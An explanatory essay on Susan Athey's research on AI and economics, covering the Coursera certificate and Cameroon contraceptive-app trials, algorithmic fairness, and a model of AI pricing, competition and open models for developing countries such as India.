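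Athey expects AI agents to apply for jobs on people's behalf and to be interviewed by employers' agents. An applicant could then pursue any number of jobs at once without taking up anyone's time. She thinks that "at some point the person needs to incur some real cost" to show that they are interested and a good fit. She does not say what the cost should be. A fee would favour applicants with money. A limit of, say, ten applications a month might work better, because applicants of any income would have to give up a better chance elsewhere to apply for a job they were unlikely to get.

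### The Coursera experiment

A certificate that employers can check is another possible signal. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, tested one with the online course company Coursera. The experiment covered about 880,000 people who completed courses in business, computing or data science between September 2022 and March 2023. All lived in developing countries or had no college degree. Coursera showed a randomly chosen half up to two reminders to add their certificate to LinkedIn and let them do it in two clicks. The others had to copy and paste a link. Anyone who clicked on a posted certificate reached a Coursera page confirming it.

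The researchers could track jobs only for the roughly 37,000 people who had given Coursera their LinkedIn address. Among them, the feature raised the share who posted the certificate by 2.8 percentage points, or 17%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as 17 percentage points.) The share reporting a new job within about a year rose by 1.0 percentage point from 17.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. A "new job" could be a new position with the same employer.

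The gain was clearest among people whose background gave them the lowest chance of finding a job, at 1.3 percentage points on a base of 11%. The estimates for everyone else were smaller but too imprecise to rule out a gain of the same size. Athey and Palikot also checked whether the gain appeared only because the reminders led people to update their profiles. The rest of the profiles were almost exactly the same length in both groups, and the gain also appeared among jobs that started at least four months later.

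For the full group, the researchers measured a short-term outcome, whether anybody viewed the certificate. The feature increased this measure by 2 to 4%. In the smaller sample, people whose certificates were viewed were also more likely to report new jobs, so views are a reasonable stand-in for employment. But the correlation does not prove that extra views lead to extra jobs. At the shoe shop, extra clicks led to few extra sales.

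Athey told If/Then that posting the credential "did have an impact on getting a job". That goes a little further than the experiment, which randomised the feature rather than the posting. The estimated effect of posting itself is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error from about zero to 50. She also agreed with the host, Kevin Cool, that a government considering subsidies for online training now has some evidence that they would probably be worth it if combined with such a feature. But everyone in the experiment had already finished a course, so it could measure the value of displaying a certificate but not whether the training was worth paying for.

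Athey warns that a credential everyone holds won't make anyone stand out. The experiment could not measure this problem well, because half of the learners did not have the feature. Coursera has since given it to everybody, so the advantage may have shrunk. Learners with the feature may also have taken some of their new jobs from people without it. AI can now answer many of the questions in an online course, so unless somebody supervises the exam, employers may come to learn as little from a certificate as they do from a cover letter.

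### The Cameroon tablet and the vetting of AI tools

Athey hopes that AI will let people with less training do care work safely, and her main example is a tablet app for nurses in Cameroon. Athey, Bergstrom and colleagues tested it at a women's hospital in Yaoundé (*Can personalized digital counseling improve consumer search for modern contraceptive methods?*, 2023). The nurse used the app to ask a woman about her health, her plans for children and which side effects she most wanted to avoid. The app then ranked the available contraceptives by how well they suited her.

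Of the 784 women in the study, about half had come for a particular contraceptive method. The app randomly assigned 399 of the others to one of two kinds of counselling. In the usual kind, the nurse briefly described every method and the woman chose which to discuss. In the new kind, the app showed its top recommendation and the nurse suggested discussing that first. At full price, 11.4% of women took up a long-acting method (an implant or an intrauterine device) after the usual counselling, and 35.3% after the new kind. Discounts raised take-up to 28.5% with the usual counselling but made no difference with the new kind.

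The tripling at full price is based on few women, because the app offered that price to only about one in five, or roughly 80. Across all prices, take-up rose from 25% to 35%. Women who saw the recommendation discussed an average of 1.7 methods instead of 1.15, and most of the additional take-up was of methods the app had ranked second or lower. The recommendation seems to have worked mainly by prolonging the conversation. This fits the theory of consumer search that Athey developed with Ellison, in which people look at more options when a list puts the most promising ones first.

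On If/Then she said the app had "a huge positive impact" and that the nurses loved it. But nurses used the tablet in both kinds of counselling, so the trial tested the recommendation and not the tablet. The trial is also weak evidence that software can make up for a lack of training, because the hospital had just given all the nurses expert training. Athey and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say that the staff who use the app should ideally be well trained and that they cannot be sure the women made better choices for themselves. Encouragingly, in a later group of patients who received the same two kinds of counselling, satisfaction was high with both and few women stopped using a long-acting method.

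Results elsewhere are mixed. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of counselling strategies* lists American studies in which computer programs that gave tailored advice were associated with greater use of effective contraception, and others that found no effect or a negative one. Training nurses to use cards describing each method had no effect on contraceptive use in Peru or Egypt. A health ministry therefore could not assume that a good idea or app would work in its own clinics.

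Ministries will need help choosing from the many easily built tools that Athey expects. She wants a modest number of tested tools that give the right answers. The Yaoundé trial took nine months, after a pilot of about six months, and somebody with today's coding tools could build several rival apps in that time. A polished app also used to show that someone had cared enough to pay for it. Clinics can no longer rely on that signal, just as Athey can't rely on polish when she judges the emails she receives.

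Athey has not set out in detail who should do the testing. In the online appendix to her presidential address, she names some organisations that help promising projects get from prototype to wide use, including Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit on whose board she sat in 2020. A single trial may not be enough, because if an app relies on a commercial language model, the supplier, often a foreign company, can change the model after the ministry has approved the app.

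### Government as user and investigator

Athey raised a related problem in September 2020, when she testified to the House Budget Committee on AI and the economic recovery from the pandemic. She began *Written Testimony* (2020) by saying that AI "seems to inspire extreme views among policy analysts". According to *How AI Can Aid in U.S. Economic Recovery* (2020), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), she described much of the AI of the previous 15 years as "automation on steroids", meaning software that follows rules people wrote. Newer systems learned their own rules from past data, and even their engineers might not fully understand them.

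Such rules can stop working when the world changes. Athey's example was a model of loan defaults that was trained on data from before COVID and might not account for the new reasons people were defaulting. A technology company can retrain its models every day, but Athey points out that lenders and hospitals may keep the same one for years. People also change their behaviour once they know the rules. If a government uses satellite images to send aid to houses that look poor, villagers have a reason to make their roofs look worse.

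She told the committee that if a worker and a machine cost the same, a firm will choose the machine, and that society "can't always count on companies to take the longer-term perspective". She therefore wanted universities and government to invest in AI that helps workers do their jobs. She was also working with Rhode Island to improve the data it used to evaluate job training. She testified two years before ChatGPT and said little about AI that can write letters or code, but the problem with the loan model applies to any system that learns from past data.

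Two years later she joined the Justice Department's antitrust division, which investigates companies that may be harming competition. In Stanford HAI's *Technology Economist Susan Athey Adds DOJ Role to Her Multidimensional Career* (2022), she said that AI moves so quickly that "it's hard for the government to keep up". According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, she responded by bringing in data scientists and the division's first chief technologist, Laura Edelson, and the Economic Analysis Group became the Expert Analysis Group. If investigators suspect that a company's ranking algorithm pushes its rivals down the results, for example, they need colleagues who can examine the code and analyse the company's data.

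Edelson said there were cases "that we couldn't even start" without that expertise. She named none, so it is hard to judge how much difference the new staff made. Her claim is still useful because she was there, and it is about opening investigations, not winning in court. Edelson returned to academia in 2023, which suggests that government may find it hard to keep such people.

### Who sets the objective

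Athey advises optimising the right objective, but that does not settle who should choose it. Her slides for the Technology Policy Institute talk *Machine learning, government, and policy analysis* (2016) list predictive policing and the collection of fines among the public uses of algorithms. A city could use its records to get more money from drivers with unpaid fines, or to warn those drivers before it clamps their cars. Athey has worked on a project to reduce clamping in New York. Economists can make either goal measurable, but the choice between them belongs to people whom voters can remove. In later slides, Athey acknowledges that AI may make government more effective "for good or bad".

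Fairness between groups involves a similar choice. An algorithm that selects applicants for interview can reject suitable people or invite unsuitable ones, and Athey notes that an employer generally cannot make both error rates equal across groups such as men and women. The conflict is unavoidable if invited applicants from each group must also be equally likely to be suitable.

Suppose that 50 of 100 local applicants are suitable, but 20 of 100 applicants from elsewhere are. In both groups, the algorithm invites 80% of the suitable people to interview, and 80% of those it invites are suitable. It therefore invites 10 of the 50 unsuitable locals (20%) but 4 of the 80 unsuitable outsiders (5%). The employer could make these last two rates equal only by letting at least one of the 80% rates differ between the groups.

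Athey nevertheless expects algorithms to make decisions fairer on the whole. They can use more information than people can, so they have less need of stereotypes, and their owners can build in limits. She cites work by Goel, Rao and Shroff on police stops, which found that the black people officers frisked were much less likely to be carrying a weapon than white people frisked in similar circumstances. The study supports her view because a statistical model exposed bias in human decisions, but an algorithm trained on officers' past choices could copy that bias. An employer can at least test an algorithm by giving it the same application under different names, which is much harder to do with a manager, though somebody has to insist on the test.

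The case for using her results in large public programmes is weaker. A hospital that volunteers for a trial may be better run than most, and the women in Yaoundé were older and more often university-educated than women in the city generally. Athey reasonably argues in the appendix that tests with real organisations are more likely to hold up in practice than tightly controlled studies. But even the effect of the New York reminders varied, raising applications by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018, when the experiment covered five colleges instead of three. In 2018, the university sent reminders to 86% of the students and left the rest as a comparison group. Other governments could do the same as they expand a programme, to find out whether it still works.

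## The price and control of AI: competition, open models and developing countries

Athey fears that a country could automate much of its work, pay AI suppliers a high price to do it, and end up with lower wages and goods that are still expensive. According to MLex's *Former US DOJ economist Athey warns of 'riots'*, she said "we're going to have riots" if competition authorities fail to ensure that AI's benefits reach consumers.

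The price of AI can determine whether a worker whose wage falls because of automation ends up better or worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wage falls from 100 to 90. If cheap AI cuts the price of goods from 100 to 80, the worker's real wage, meaning what the wage can buy, rises to 112.5 (90 ÷ 0.80). If AI is expensive and the price of goods falls only to 95, the real wage drops to 94.7 (90 ÷ 0.95).

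### A country that imports its AI

Athey developed the argument into a mathematical model with Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025). In the model, a small country buys AI from a foreign supplier with market power, the ability to keep prices above what competition would allow. Everything the country pays for AI goes abroad. They think this is also a reasonable approximation for a country that has its own AI companies if those companies' profits do not circulate widely.

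The country has two sectors. One, which could include care and teaching, uses only people. In the other, many firms sell similar but not identical products. Each firm can keep its old method, which uses skilled and unskilled workers, or switch to AI, which replaces all the unskilled ones. The displaced workers move to the first sector, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so their wage falls.

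The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for the right to use it at all. A higher usage fee makes every product more expensive to produce. A higher access fee makes it more expensive to be in business, so fewer firms survive and customers have fewer products to choose from.

The AI supplier can raise its fees only until firms would rather go back to the old method. Suppose a product used to cost 100 to make, with 30 going to skilled labour and 70 to unskilled labour. Once most firms have switched to AI, unskilled wages fall and the same unskilled labour costs 60, so a firm could make the product the old way for 90. A firm using AI still spends 30 on skilled labour, so the supplier can charge it up to 60 per product. A monopolist will usually charge the full 60.

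The cost of the product then falls only from 100 to 90, entirely because unskilled labour has become cheaper. If people spend half their income on such products, their cost of living falls by about 5%, while the displaced workers' wages have fallen by 14%. The country can lose too. A firm charged the most it would pay for AI gains nothing by using it, but the money it used to pay local workers now goes abroad.

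Athey and Scott Morton call the limit on the two fees the adoption frontier. It depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere, because a firm would have to match that wage to hire them back. In symbols, firms use AI as long as

p ≤ m × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

where p is the usage fee and φ the access fee. The cost of the old method at the new wages is m (90 in the example), s is the cost of the skilled labour that AI users still need (30), and F is a firm's other fixed costs. A higher σ means that customers switch more readily between firms' products.

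Under this formula, capping only one fee may achieve little. Suppose σ is 5 and the government limits the usage fee to 50. Each product now costs 80 to make, and the supplier can add an access fee worth 60% of a firm's other fixed costs before any firm wants to go back. About 38% of the firms would disappear. The surviving products would be 11% cheaper, but if wages and incomes stayed the same, the loss of choice would exactly cancel consumers' gain from lower prices. Athey and Scott Morton therefore say that a government would have to control both fees, though they warn that limiting profits too aggressively could weaken the incentive to develop better AI.

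The formula also implies that if governments pay for more jobs in care and teaching, as Athey hopes, a monopolist can charge more for AI. This is because better jobs elsewhere raise the wage a firm would need to offer to return to its old method. The displaced workers would still earn more, but some of the benefit to the country would go abroad. That is a good reason to combine such spending with control of the fees, as the paper suggests.

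### Losing twice

In her talks, Athey argues that low prices make up for a worker's lower wage. But in Athey and Scott Morton's model, the real wages of displaced workers typically fall, even though cheap AI usually makes the country better off. These workers gain only if prices fall by a larger percentage than their wages do. Suppose their wage drops to 75 instead of 90, while cheap AI cuts prices to 80. Their real wage is then 93.8. If the supplier later raises its fees and prices climb to 90, their real wage falls again, to 83.3.

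The paper calls this "double harm". The second loss is surprising because in traditional models, displaced workers benefit when machines get more expensive, since firms buy fewer machines and hire some people back. In the paper's model, a firm either uses AI or does not, so a modest rise in fees makes goods more expensive without restoring any jobs. However, higher fees also shrink the sector that uses AI, and some of its skilled workers move to the other sector. If that sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in fairly fixed proportions, the newcomers make the unskilled workers more productive and can raise their pay.

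Athey and Scott Morton did not use data to estimate how likely any of this is, and they describe the model as "deliberately stylized". In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek credit Athey and Scott Morton's paper with analysing why AI markets tend towards concentration. But its equations assume a supplier with market power, so they can show what a monopolist would do but not whether there will be one.

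### Whether AI should be cheap

Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, was the paper's discussant at the conference where Athey and Scott Morton presented it, and the conference volume includes her reply, *Comment on “Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare”* (Tucker, 2025). She described what she had written for the conference on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025). She said that economists who fear both lost jobs and monopoly prices are imagining a monthly subscription whose price can rise without limit, but that nobody knows yet how AI companies will make their money.

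Her example is the web in the late 1990s. People worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a place in its browser's menu of "channels", which would have made publishing more expensive and left fewer publishers. This resembled the fear of a high access fee. Instead, the menu disappeared, advertising paid for most of the web, and publishing became easier. Tucker also said that even two-year-old predictions about how hard it would be to enter the AI market had proved completely wrong.

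This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of AI monopoly, but it is a weaker objection to the model, which is about AI sold to firms. Advertising is unlikely to pay for the software that processes a bank's loans. Tucker treats sales to firms as a separate case, in which the outcome depends on how much suppliers compete with each other and how much their customers do, and Athey would agree. Tucker also observed that many AI companies charge a usage fee for each query because their own costs are per query.

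Another possible objection is that expensive AI would give workers time to adjust. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) asked how an AI company with a social conscience should set its prices. A monopolist makes the most profit when (P − C)/P = 1/ε, where P is the price, C is the cost of one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. They replace the 1 with a number, M, that reflects the company's other aims. If a unit costs 10 and ε is 2, a company that wants only profit (M = 1) charges 20. One that also values society's gains might have an M of 0.5 and charge 13.3, while one that values stable jobs instead might have an M of 1.2 and charge 25.

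The case for higher prices in the short run therefore applies only to a company that cares about avoiding disruption and gives no weight to consumers' gains, and it weakens as workers move to other occupations. Lehr and Restrepo applied their formulas to 525 American jobs, assuming for each an AI that could do the work at half the cost. In every job the gains in efficiency far outweighed concerns about inequality, because the losses were not concentrated among low-paid workers. They conclude that AI companies with considerable market power should mostly refrain from using that power. A monopolist already slows automation by charging too much, so a tax on AI would hurt consumers and add only modest protection for workers. Restrepo sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, which would benefit from the advice against taxes but not from the advice to charge less.

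Both papers support low AI prices, but their models differ on how high prices affect workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, people and AI produce the same thing side by side, so any limit on AI supports wages. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a small price increase saves no jobs. A call centre that automates its whole service at once would fit the second model, while a firm that gradually hires fewer juniors looks more like the first. A country that imports AI has an even stronger interest in low prices than Lehr and Restrepo's figures suggest, because those figures count the AI company's profits as a gain to society, and the profits would go abroad.

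Lehr and Restrepo also find that concerns about inequality and disruption matter more when AI suppliers compete. If Athey gets the competition she wants, high prices will no longer slow automation, so displaced workers will have a stronger claim to government help.

### Competition and open models

Athey's main practical conclusion is that some competition is far better than none. In the earlier example, a monopolist could charge 60 for AI. If the AI costs the monopolist 10 to run, a rival with costs of 20 could push the price down towards 20, even if it never won a customer. An open model, which anyone can download, run and adapt, can have the same effect. If a firm could do the job with an open model for 20, a supplier could charge much more only if its own model was better. The firm would need staff who could run the open model, or another company to do it.

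Competition among model developers may not be enough to keep AI prices low. Athey and Scott Morton point out that AI also depends on chips, applications and ways of reaching customers, and that a bottleneck in any of these can keep the final price high. They mention Nvidia's dominance in chips and the companies that control phone operating systems and office software. If one of these companies also sells AI, it can make it hard for rivals to reach its users. In her interview with Chitravanshi and Mishra, Athey also stressed interoperability, the ability of products from different companies to work together. A hospital that can easily move its records to another supplier can more easily refuse a price increase.

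*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review from the International Center for Law & Economics, presents monopoly as less of a concern. It finds limited support for rules that assume lasting monopoly power, because open-source components and ordinary contracts already give firms broad access to AI. That may be true while good open models exist, but somebody has to keep paying to develop them and giving them away. Athey is also somewhat wary of regulation, warning that rules can protect incumbents. A large company can spread compliance costs over many more customers than a newcomer can.

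The main argument against open models is security, which Athey says governments must weigh. A company that provides its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It cannot take back a model it has published, and criminals can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. A related worry is that competition in general may lead companies to release models sooner and test them less. Athey and Scott Morton's economic model includes neither danger, so its results on prices are not enough to decide how open AI should be.

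Athey and Scott Morton note that the arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, showed how difficult it may be to stop other countries from catching up. If so, an American ban on open models would take a cheap alternative away from American firms without keeping the technology from China. A ban could still make sense if the greatest danger came from small groups that cannot build a model themselves. But those groups could download a foreign model instead, so the ban would work only if the other countries with good open models joined in.

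### Local adaptation and small firms

Most developing countries will probably import their AI, so the argument about prices matters a lot to them. Athey gave several interviews in India in December 2025, and in June 2026 she spoke in Washington about AI's impact on developing countries, in the World Bank's *Keynote Address by Susan Athey ABCDE 2026* (2026).

Athey sees an opening for Indian companies. She told the *Indian Express* that India needs customisation "for language, for local services, local data context" that global models often do not provide, according to *Customise AI for India* (2026), a blog post that quotes the interview. *Customization Gap is India's Edge in AI*, a summary on the website of O.P. Jindal Global University, adds that she expects local firms to act as "implementing partners" who make a general model work for a particular customer. Much of the demand comes from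 government, so it has a chance to support domestic companies. She also worried that developing countries could become net importers of AI, lose their bargaining power and pay high markups.

Buying from domestic companies keeps the profits in the country, but it does not guarantee low prices. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, can give the owners political power and make them harder to tax. SuperKalam's *'Global AI models don't customise enough; India has a big opportunity'* reports that Athey wants copyright law to balance the needs of AI start-ups with those of news organisations. If training data became very expensive, only the largest companies could afford it.

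India's experience since then mostly supports her emphasis on applications. In October 2026, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* found that India was building AI computing capacity faster than it could use it, and that its domestic capacity was severely underused despite subsidised rates. India therefore seems to lack useful products, and customers for them, more than computing capacity.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, wants India to build more of its own AI. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he says that India exports data and imports intelligence, much as it once exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. But Sarvam, which has government-supported access to chips, will also offer a service for running open models, including several from China. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*,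 Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame this less on the company than on a government that supports a few chosen firms without building an industry around them.

By Athey's reasoning, Sarvam's service could help even if none of the models were Indian, because local firms could switch to it if American suppliers raised their prices. Many already know how to use such models. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, reports that 76% of Indian start-ups have built products with open-source AI.

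Athey also hopes that cheaper software will help the tiny firms common in poor countries grow. For these firms, how suppliers charge for AI may matter as much as how much they charge. A trader who earns $3,000 a year could pay a few cents per question but probably not $600 a year for access.

Cheap AI could still hurt a country that relies on exporting labour-intensive services. If firms everywhere automate, the world price of those services falls. Athey and Scott Morton give outsourced call centres as an example. They left exports out of their main model, but say a fall in such exports would worsen the problems it describes.

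### Being cut off, or never served

A country that depends on foreign AI can lose access to it as well as money. Athey and Scott Morton raise the possibility that a hostile trading partner could gain control of a dominant supplier and use it to weaken the country's industries. They also warn that automation can destroy skills and supply chains that are expensive to rebuild. In the earlier example, a firm could return to its old method at a cost of 90. If that cost rose to 130 because nobody remembered how to do the work, the supplier could charge 100 for AI instead of 60.

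Users can lose access to a model even if its supplier is not hostile. Kohli (2026) reports in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and that the company could comply only by shutting them down for everyone. Kohli concludes that countries need AI of their own. But a firm that had already downloaded an open model could have kept using it, which is one of the reasons Athey recommends open models to India.

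Building a national model is an expensive form of insurance. A government could instead keep an open model ready for essential services and use better foreign models the rest of the time. The backup would require computers and trained staff, and it would become outdated if developers stopped publishing new open models.

Small countries also risk having too few suppliers to begin with. Athey cautions that over-regulation can leave a country unserved, and Athey and Scott Morton note that some global companies may not bother to adapt their products for small markets. Suppose AI suppliers could earn a total of $12 million a year in a small country, split equally. If adapting to the language and obeying the rules costs each of them $3 million, four can stay. If new rules raise that cost to $7 million, only one can stay and it has a monopoly, and at $13 million none can. A small country could lower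 the cost by accepting products that a larger country's regulator has already approved, as many do with medicines, but that regulator would probably not have tested how well the AI works in the small country's language.
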